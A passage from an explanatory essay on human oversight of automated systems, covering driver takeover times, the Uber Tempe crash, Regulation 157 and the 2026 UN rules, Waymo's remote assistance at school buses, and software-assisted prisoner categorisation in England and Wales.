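The average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Takeover times are skewed to the right, with most drivers taking a few seconds and some taking much longer. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If those times follow a log-normal curve, which Eriksson and colleagues used for their own data, a system that allowed 3.61 seconds for the response would give about 40 per cent of these drivers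 too little time. One in twenty would take more than 7 seconds, and one in a hundred more than 9.6.

The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) also advised designers to plan for the range of takeover times, not just the average, after drivers under no pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver also widen the gap between the average and the slowest drivers. They warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget. Crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and studies usually exclude participants who never responded from the mean.

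Recent British research found that some drivers were slow to take over even when there was no emergency. For the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), 97 people in two simulators read magazines, played Tetris, solved puzzles or pretended to eat popcorn until the car asked them to take over. Some took longer than the ten seconds that international rules for automated lane keeping allow, but they had not been told of that limit, only to take over when they felt ready and safe. Putting the lid back on a pen could delay them. One site stopped timing when the participant first used the wheel or pedals, and the other when the participant said "Ready to drive".

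Many experiments give drivers seven seconds between the takeover request and the obstacle, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this is too short for most drivers in real conditions. They propose adding a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time. In the studies they compared, the recommended intervals exceeded the typical takeover time of 2.65 seconds by an average of 6 seconds, for a total of about 8.7 seconds. The buffer usefully corrects the habit of treating the first touch of the wheel as the end of the task, but the 8.7-second figure is an average of averages from studies that define a good takeover differently.

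More warning time isn't always better, because drivers who are asked to take over before they can see anything wrong may mistake the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to adjust the warning time to the driver and the road. That would help only where the car can detect the problem early enough for the timing to be adjusted.

### Reacting is not the same as being in control

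A driver who has touched the brake may still need much more time to drive well. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), the standard early demonstration of this, reports results from 37 drivers in a simulator. The automation switched off either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both cases, steering took around 35 to 40 seconds to settle. Drivers who could predict the switch-off watched the road more steadily afterwards.

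Those 40 seconds are how long small movements within the lane took to return to a stable pattern. A driver can brake for a barrier before then, while still weaving slightly. But the result shows that a driver who has just taken over is less prepared for a second problem, such as a lane that narrows straight after the first obstacle.

In the British simulators, phone users often took over quickly while still busy with the phone. They would rank among the better drivers if only takeover time were measured. Participants also rarely checked their mirrors after the request to take over, which would matter if they had to change lanes to avoid the obstacle.

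The largest body of evidence from real roads comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), which collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of level 2 cars. It studied time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. Half of the conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds, but roughly a quarter were still unresolved after five.

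Simple geometry explains part of this finding, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second. Braking 1.7 metres per second squared harder than the car in front is just enough to avoid a collision. But Wang and Zhou derive a formula by which time to collision starts to rise only if this difference in braking is twice as large. A driver can therefore be braking hard enough to avoid a collision while time to collision is still falling. The finding is best read as a warning against assuming that a driver is safe as soon as they take over.

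Most of these drivers were not responding to an alarm, either. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted first and the system switched off afterwards, typically within a tenth of a second. Wang and Zhou measure times from when the assistance switches off, so their figures do not show how long drivers take to respond to a takeover request. The recordings come from the researchers' own drives and from people who had fitted their cars with openpilot, a driver assistance and logging system. These drivers may know their cars unusually well.

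### The Uber crash, second by second

The Uber test car whose late alarm Chiodo and colleagues discuss, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. This timeline follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

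| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicted each time that she would stay out of the car's path | Still looking down |
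| 1.5 | Registered an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency, then held back braking for one second without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown | Had not yet acted |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | Disengaged | Braked |

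The relabelling was so damaging because the software discarded the record of an object's movement every time it changed the object's label. Uber added the one-second pause deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no danger. When an emergency called for very hard braking, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent the crash after the pause, the system sounded an alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

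The car was travelling at 40.5 mph when the alarm sounded. With braking at 7 metres per second squared, v/(2a) is 1.3 seconds, so even an operator who responded instantly would have hit the pedestrian. This operator had taken three seconds to respond to an audible alert earlier in the trip, and by the formula she needed 4.4 seconds of warning. The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, which was early enough, but the software did not interpret the sensor data in time.

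If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency, without the pause, it would have struck her at about 17 mph instead of 39. The actual reduction in speed would have been smaller, because Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up.

But the operator's job was to watch the road, and nobody had told her to wait for an alarm. The NTSB found that streetlights lit the pedestrian's path and that nothing blocked the view. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection. The investigators appear to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds that a stop takes from the time before impact, although a braking car travels only half as far in that time as one that isn't braking. The driver therefore probably had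 nearly a second longer in each case, which strengthens their conclusion that an attentive operator would likely have had time to stop.

The driver was not attentive. A television programme was streaming to her phone account throughout the drive, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. On the previous lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction.

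### What the investigators, Uber and the prosecutors did next

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The agency does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

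Some of Uber's choices had removed other chances to prevent the crash. About five months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, because Uber's and Volvo's radar could interfere and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands.

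Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk with its own systems switched on. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the automatic brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car missed her in 17 cases and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, though a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also showed the car avoiding a dummy or slowing sharply. By the formula above, the warning alone would have left the driver only 1.1 seconds to respond, so most of the benefit came from automatic braking, which required no action from the driver.

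When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it left Volvo's systems on. Uber's own software no longer paused before braking, braked even when that could only lessen the impact, and kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object. Uber calculated that a newer version of the software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The company also put a second person back in the car and cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. The NTSB asked federal regulators to require companies to submit safety assessments before such tests, and to check that the companies' plans included adequate monitoring of the operator.

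In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture, the county attorney handling the case said there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide how far she was responsible for the death and how far it resulted from the car's one-second delay between detecting the danger and alerting her.

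This is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but it is an awkward example because Vasquez had meaningful time to react and spent it looking at a screen. The calculation supports both the claim that a person watching the road could probably have prevented the death and the claim that a person relying on the alarm could not have. People on either side tend to treat these claims as incompatible.

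### Boeing's four seconds

Aircraft makers also have to choose what response time to assume. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing assumed, in line with US certification guidance, that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and begin to counter it within about four seconds. An investigation by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives, published in 2020, found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

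Four seconds is plausible for a typical trained pilot who meets one clear fault, but in the two accidents the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings. Boeing had left those warnings out when it tested the assumption in simulators. One test pilot's slow response is strong evidence against a design that becomes catastrophic when a single person takes ten seconds, even though it is weak evidence about pilots in general. A carmaker makes the same kind of assumption if its level 3 system is safe only when everyone responds as fast as the average driver.

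### What driver monitoring can and cannot do

If drivers are slow to respond mainly because they have stopped watching the road, cameras that track their eyes and head could help. These cameras can prompt an inattentive driver to look up and help the car estimate how much warning that driver will need. Liang and colleagues rate visual attention as a strong predictor of delayed responses, though glare or anything that blocks the camera can disrupt the measurement. Sensors for mental state, such as heart-rate trackers, are less dependable.

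Merat and colleagues' experiment partly tested the first job, since in one version the automation switched off whenever the driver looked away for ten seconds. Around half the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road by the third switch-off. So monitoring can change behaviour quickly, but this penalty returns control to drivers when they are looking away, and their gaze was less steady afterwards than when the automation switched off at set times.

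Uber's experience shows that recording operators achieves little by itself. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. In Tempe, a chime three seconds into Vasquez's final look down would have left her about 1.6 seconds to react and still stop in time. An earlier chime would probably have helped more, because seven of her glances in the last three minutes had lasted at least three seconds.

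A driver can watch the road without noticing what is there, and Ford's BlueCruise depends heavily on the driver noticing. It is a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera checks where they are looking. NHTSA opened an investigation in April 2024, after two night-time crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. When the agency widened the inquiry in January 2025, it reported that the cruise control was designed not to respond to stationary objects detected at long range when the car was travelling at 62 mph or faster, to avoid false alarms. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems, including how they monitor drivers. It rated 11 poor, including BlueCruise.

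On such a road the car may not issue a takeover request, and the camera can only make it more likely that the driver is looking ahead. At 70 mph, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond has to recognise an unlit, stationary car from almost 150 metres away, farther than most dipped headlights reach.

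## Deciding what a vehicle does until a person answers

Some drivers will always be slow to take over and a few won't respond at all, so an automated vehicle's designers have to decide what it does in the meantime. It can keep driving, slow down, stop in its lane, pull over, or release the controls whether or not anyone has taken them.

Keeping the same speed while waiting for the driver disturbs other traffic least, but a car at 116 km/h travels 322 metres in ten seconds. Slowing down at once can remove the deadline for the driver to respond. A car at that speed, 300 metres from a closed lane, would reach it in 9.3 seconds. If it started braking gently when it alerted the driver, at 2 metres per second squared, it would stop after about 260 metres even if the driver never responded. Braking early increases the risk that another vehicle will hit the car from behind, often when the driver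 was about to take over anyway.

A car stopped in its lane can no longer hit anything, but other vehicles may run into it, especially on a motorway at night. Pulling over is usually better, but it requires a free hard shoulder and sensors that cover the car's side and rear. Releasing the controls is safe only if a person has already taken over.

Engineers call an automatic stop of this kind a minimal risk manoeuvre. The stop may still be risky, because it only has to be the least dangerous option available at the time.

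### Ten seconds under Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has the most detailed rules on what happens when a driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. It covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. Drivers may use these systems only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The version in force since January 2023 sets out the following sequence.

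| Time since the takeover request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal, add a sound or a vibration, and shut off films or games on its own screens. It keeps driving and may slow down |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthen the warning and include one the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin the minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over, and switch on the hazard lights |
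| Until it stands still | Aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and head for the safest stopping place it can reach |
| After it stops | Switch the system off, keep the hazard lights on, and stay put until somebody moves the car manually |

A car at 130 km/h that keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared covers about 525 metres before it stops. For events known in advance, such as reaching a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to complete this stop before the event. A driver who takes longer than ten seconds to respond, as some did in the British simulators, can still take over, though the car may already be slowing with its hazard lights on.

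For roadworks, bad weather or a load that has fallen off a lorry, the car makes its request when it detects the problem, which may be much closer than 525 metres. The regulation doesn't rely on the driver in these cases. The system must be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which it may operate. If braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would not prevent a collision, it must make an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. The car therefore remains responsible for avoiding obstacles during the ten seconds, and the design can work even if the driver has no time to respond to a sudden hazard.

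This makes a car's top speed depend on how far it can detect obstacles. KrASIA's insider said the cameras in systems like the SU7's are reliable only to 60 metres. By the braking formula, a car braking at 5 metres per second squared could stop within that distance from at most 88 km/h, and less once the computer's processing time is counted. Makers of level 2 systems can allow higher speeds and rely on the driver to watch the road beyond the camera's range.

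The regulation also requires the car to check that somebody is there to answer. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must request a takeover. Otherwise, it must have detected at least two kinds of sign, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it must request a takeover.

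Under these limits, a driver who faints just after showing two signs of life could count as available for 30 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of warning and at least 10 seconds of takeover request. The car might drive for 55 seconds, almost two kilometres at 130 km/h, before it begins its final stop. The regulation sets an earliest time for that stop but no latest time. This is tolerable only because the system must keep avoiding obstacles throughout.

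Stopping in a live lane remains the weakest part of the scheme. Since 2023, a system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre so that it can reach a hard shoulder. Slower systems may stop where they are, which is less of a problem in the traffic jams that carmakers first designed them for.

### Releasing control just before impact

The worst option is to release control when a crash is about to happen and nobody has taken over. The best-known examples are the Tesla crashes in which NHTSA found that Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than a second before impact.

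A person can do little in one second, but a machine that is already monitoring the road can use that time to brake. Suppose a car travelling at 116 km/h is one second, or 32 metres, from a barrier. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared for the whole distance, it hits the barrier at about 82 km/h, with half its original kinetic energy. If braking depends on a driver who needs a second to respond, the car hits the barrier at 116 km/h. So if the system stops controlling the car at this point and no emergency brake takes over, the driver cannot make up for the lost braking.

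NHTSA's finding doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to shift blame. Software may switch off because it can no longer work out a path, and Wang and Zhou's recordings show that drivers often switch a system off themselves by braking or steering at the last moment. Whatever the reason, a careless reader of the crash data could miss that the system had been active until just before the crash. NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes in which the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a late switch-off doesn't remove a crash from the statistics.

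In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update that added warnings and checks. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Both actions mainly concerned driver attention, and more warnings do not help a driver who gets control back with half a second left to react.

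Under Regulation 157, a level 3 system must not deactivate just because it faces a collision that it can't fully avoid. After asking the driver to take over, it may switch off only if the driver steers, brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel, or if the driver takes hold of the wheel and the car's sensors confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay the handover until the danger has passed. After the handover, automatic emergency braking must stay on, and the car must not switch by itself to a lower level of continuous assistance that a driver could mistake for the level 3 system. The exception is a severe failure, for which the manufacturer may propose a different strategy but must have it assessed.

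None of this covers Autopilot, which is a level 2 system, or binds anyone in the United States. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* pointed out in 2023 that no state had adopted the ten-second period. In that commentary, William Widen and Philip Koopman also ask whether a car could put its driver in an unrecoverable position at the moment of the request, so that even ten seconds would not help.

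### The rules adopted in 2026

Regulation 157 covers one kind of motorway system. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, including those with no driver. The rules have two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, members of a 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals, while the United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition.

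The 1958 version, Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a treaty notice issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), member countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It should take effect at the end of January 2027. Countries that use the 1998 version have to write it into their own law before it applies there.

The new rules require a system to drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, monitor how their vehicles perform on the road, and fit a device that records safety-relevant data. The rules take a different approach from Regulation 157. A session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*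 (2026) describes them as relying more on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, than on tests with a pass mark. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) warned that without independent assessment, a safety case could leave the manufacturer as the only judge of its own product.

The rules distinguish systems that rely on a person as a fallback from systems that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security software company AUTOCRYPT, the first kind must check that the person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or nobody responds to the request, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", roughly a safe stop.

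Sometimes a person is available but has too little time to take over. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed an amendment that would require the system to make a safe stop in this case instead of handing over to an unprepared person, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. They also want escalating warnings and a gradual transfer in which the system can take back full control if the person is not driving safely. Regulation 157 already contains some of these requirements, so the five delegations' proposal suggests that the newer text is less explicit. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

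### Why few carmakers sell level 3

A car that satisfies Regulation 157 can stop for obstacles by itself, monitor its driver and, in faster versions, move to the hard shoulder. Its maker has paid for most of the technology that a driverless motorway car needs, but the buyer is still not allowed to sleep while the car drives.

Carmakers have both launched and shelved level 3 systems. Honda leased 100 level 3 saloons in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later in Nevada and California, and BMW offered a similar option in Germany from 2024. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, had developed a system but shelved it because of its cost and doubts about demand. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class for much the same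 reasons. China's government, by contrast, approved two level 3 models in December 2025, from Changan and from BAIC's Arcfox brand, for use on specified roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

The retreat from level 3 in Europe suggests that most buyers won't pay what a handover with a proper fallback costs when a level 2 system, which leaves the fallback to them, feels almost the same to use. It doesn't show that level 3 is unsafe.

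### The school bus in Austin

A level 4 vehicle has no driver to alert, but it may still consult a person. In remote assistance, a distant worker sends the vehicle information or advice while its software continues to drive. The vehicle can usually stop and wait for the answer, so the worker should not face the time pressure that causes drivers to fail.

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. In Texas, drivers in both directions must stop for these signals on a road with no central divide, like this one. An empty Jaguar operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was coming the other way. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

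The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based on video, describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car went past before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

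The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, or said how long the worker took or what the worker could see. The form of the question may have affected the answer. It combines two conditions, so a worker who saw a school bus but couldn't make out its lights might give the same answer as one who saw a delivery van. And if "yes" and "no" were the only choices, a worker who was unsure had no way to say so.

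The more basic problem is that a single piece of advice was enough to cancel a safe default. The car had correctly stopped and could have stayed there until the bus retracted its stop arms. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, it asked a person one real question at the end of its calculation, and the answer determined the result, even though remote assistance is by definition only advice.

An engineer might let the person's answer override the software because the car requests help when its software is uncertain. How reliable that answer is, though, depends on how likely danger was before the car requested help. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software correctly estimates a 90 per cent chance that the bus is loading, and that remote workers get such questions wrong 2 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such stops, 900 buses are loading, and workers wrongly answer "No" for 18 of them. The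 other 100 are not loading, and workers rightly answer "No" for 98. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers, or about 16 per cent, would send the car past a loading bus, even though the workers are right 98 per cent of the time.

If the car had estimated only a 10 per cent chance of danger, the same calculation would give about 0.2 per cent, and one worker's answer might be enough. A sensible design would therefore let one worker confirm a stop, but require at least two to agree before cancelling it when the car's sensors strongly suggest danger.

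### What a second check would cost

With the same invented figures, requiring a second worker, judging independently, to also answer "No" would cut the share of dangerous answers from 16 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because both workers would look at the same pictures and could make the same mistake.

Having a second worker check school bus encounters would cost little. Waymo says its vehicles encounter school buses thousands of times a week across the United States. If there were 5,000 encounters and each took 30 seconds of the second worker's time, the total would be about 42 hours a week, roughly one full-time job. The company would need more than one person on duty because school buses all run at the same hours, but most encounters would presumably not need a second opinion.

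The other drawback is delay. The car should be waiting anyway if the bus is loading, so the delay matters only when it isn't, and then the car blocks a lane for perhaps half a minute longer. A cheaper alternative needs no second person: the car could stay stopped while its own cameras still detect an extended stop arm, whatever the worker answers, and escalate the case if nothing changes after a minute or two.

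Second checks can't be added everywhere, because a car that stops to wait for an answer can become a hazard. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled, some of them in intersections, and blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo explained that its cars could treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation, and that the surge of requests created a backlog. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* also describes a police officer in Austin who had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo. Stopping was the safe default beside the school bus, and the case for a second check there rests on the danger to a child crossing the road. That case wouldn't carry over to every request a car might send.

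### The recall and Waymo's defence

The incident on East Oltorf Street was one of many. In October 2025, NHTSA had opened an investigation into Waymo cars that passed school buses. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. Austin's school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Two days after the January incident, the district recorded another, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more, on 25 March, which the NTSB added to its investigation.

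On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA says the defect is that a car may slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it. An update that makes cars better at recognising buses would not fix this if a worker's wrong answer can still set the car moving.

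Waymo replies that its cars are better than people at stopping for school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, points out in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that none of the events involved a collision and that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year. On East Oltorf Street, five drivers passed the bus, and none is known to have stopped first. More broadly, Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than a human benchmark across 56.7 million driverless miles.

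The comparison with human drivers' 10,000 violations means little unless we know how often they and Waymo's cars each encounter a stopped school bus. By late January, about halfway through the school year, Waymo had at least two dozen violations in Austin. At that pace it would reach about 50 in a year, or 0.5 per cent of the human total. Its cars would be doing better than people only if they made up more than about 0.5 per cent of the traffic that encounters stopped school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that they do perhaps ten times worse than people. He is a safety engineer and a frequent critic of the industry, and neither his estimate nor Waymo's confidence is an official finding.

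Even if Waymo is right about the average, the company knows of a specific fault and can suspend the behaviour in every car at once, which isn't possible with a crowd of individual drivers. Koopman lists steps short of taking the cars off the road, such as putting safety drivers in them during school hours or using tracking software to route them away from buses. He also suggests that states give robotaxi companies penalty points, as they do drivers, and force them to suspend operations after repeated violations.

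### The people who answer

In 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox about their remote workers. All seven refused to say how often those workers step in, School Bus Fleet reports. Only Waymo used workers overseas, and a substantial share of its remote workers had no American driving licence. Waymo told Markey that it had some 3,000 cars and about 70 workers on duty worldwide at any time, around half of them in the Philippines. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, which is plenty when cars rarely need help but far too few if a power cut leaves them all needing it at once.

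The answer on 12 January came from Michigan, so unfamiliarity with American traffic law doesn't explain it. Unfamiliarity is still a fair worry, because a worker who has never driven in the United States may not know that traffic in both directions must stop for a school bus.

Markey also found that connection delays varied widely and that each company had set its own limit for what was dangerous. How much delay matters depends on the task. A car steered remotely at 35 mph would travel about eight metres before a command delayed by half a second took effect. The same delay is trivial when a worker is answering a question from a stationary car, and a system that waits safely could tolerate a delay of a minute.

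In October 2026, British officials asked the UN working group to distinguish these tasks by using different terms for a worker who gives information and one who drives. They also raised the possibility of requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. In the United States, NHTSA is considering a chapter on remote assistance in its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

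Consumer Reports has asked that incident reports state whether the system requested a takeover, began a minimal risk manoeuvre or used remote assistance. NHTSA could then count how many cars passed school buses because a remote worker told them the way was clear.

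## Checking whether prison staff really decide a prisoner's security level

The officer who classifies a new prisoner in England or Wales has days to decide and full authority to reject the computer's suggestion. The written procedure can't show whether officers use that time and authority.

### How a prisoner gets a category

For decades, each prison classified its prisoners on paper. Peter Dawson, a former governor then running the Prison Reform Trust, a charity, told a House of Lords committee that staff did a calculation with weighted factors and applied a good deal of judgement to the result, and that headquarters could see little of either (Justice and Home Affairs Committee, *New technologies and the application of the law*, 2021). Muir (2020) writes in *Intelligent justice?*, a paper for a policing think tank, that the old system relied purely on the type of offence and the length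 of the sentence. An organised criminal serving a short sentence for a minor offence could therefore look harmless. In 2018 the justice secretary, David Gauke, put £1 million into a digital replacement as part of a campaign against organised crime in prisons.

The Digital Categorisation Service is an online form connected to prison records. A first classification now goes through four steps:

1. The service collects information about the prisoner and highlights signs of risk.
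2. It suggests a category.
3. The prison offender manager, the officer in charge of the case, adds other information, keeps or changes the suggestion, and records the reasons.
4. A more senior manager approves the category or sends it back.

The 2021 version of HMPPS's policy explicitly required a manager's countersignature. The manager had to be senior to the officer, have a role in assessing risk, and record reasons in the service. The 2025 version only implies this step, in a rule about who should reconsider a disputed category, but it makes each prison's head of offender management responsible for checking the quality of decisions. A few cases go to a higher level. For example, the governor must decide whether to send a prisoner to an open prison if they have five years or more left to serve.

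HMPPS mentions a suggested category only for a prisoner's first classification. At later reviews, the service still highlights risk information, which can influence an officer's decision even though there is no suggestion to override. In the year to November 2024, staff used the service for about 83,000 reviews and 50,000 first classifications.

The policy also requires staff to put a new prisoner in a closed prison if they don't know enough to judge whether an open one could manage his risk. This is a defensible way to protect the public, but it means an officer with no time to find the missing information can choose the stricter category and still be following the rules.

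### What the software and the officer both rely on

Nobody outside the prison service knows exactly how the program arrives at its suggestion. It uses data from prisons, the police and the National Crime Agency, but the Ministry of Justice refused on security grounds to tell journalists which intelligence systems it draws on. The ministry has published the program's code along with a guide for developers, *A digital service for categorising prisoners*. The guide shows that the form sends requests to a separate program called Risk Profiler, but the guide contains no scoring rules.

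HMPPS gives the officer a long list of things to consider, including previous convictions, any history of escape, intelligence from the prison's security department, links to organised crime, drug use, and scores from the Offender Assessment System (OASys), the main tool for assessing risk and needs in prison and probation. OASys is itself partly algorithmic. According to Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, the OASys database holds more than seven million scores.

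An officer who checks the suggestion against the file may therefore find the same mistake in both. The Prison Reform Trust (2025), which runs an advice service for prisoners, reports that offender managers copy and paste wrong information from one OASys report into the next, which makes the original error hard to trace. The Spectator's *Can AI prevent prison violence?* (2025) gives an extreme example from the inquest into the death of Rajwinder Singh at Wandsworth prison in 2023. Staff logs of visits to his cell did not match the prison's CCTV, which nobody could have discovered from the paperwork alone. An officer can add an independent check by talking to the prisoner or to wing staff, but this takes time, and recently convicted prisoners may be unknown to everyone at the prison.

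Police intelligence is harder still to check. It can include officers' impressions and tips from informants, and prison staff may see only a summary. Muir points to the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix, a database of suspected gang members, as a warning. The data protection regulator found that the matrix didn't clearly separate victims from perpetrators. If a victim's entry affected his security category, prison staff might have no way of knowing that he was listed because someone had attacked him.

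### The violence estimate and the person who is "always" involved

HMPPS's *Violence in Prisons Estimator* record, published in April 2025, describes one ingredient, a model that predicts how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the next year. The model uses the prisoner's age, time in custody, days since the last assault, and the number and rate of assaults, overall and in the past 12 months. It is an Explainable Boosting Machine, which largely adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see how much of the estimate comes from age and how much from past violence.

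An estimate of 2 means that prisoners with a similar profile were involved in two incidents a year on average. It is a much weaker guide to how one man will behave, and an officer who reads it as "this man will attack two people" has misunderstood it. If incidents happened at random at that rate, the chance of a year without any would be e⁻², or about 14 per cent. Violence tends to cluster in fewer people, so the true share of prisoners with no incidents is probably higher.

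The estimate is also least reliable when the categorisation service suggests a category. HMPPS warns that the figure may be less reliable for people who are new to custody, as many are at their first classification. It trained the model on about 45,000 prisoners who had spent at least 95 per cent of a year in prison, which excluded people who came and went on short sentences. In tests on 2019 data, the model clearly performed better than a simple assault rate, but the record gives no accuracy figures.

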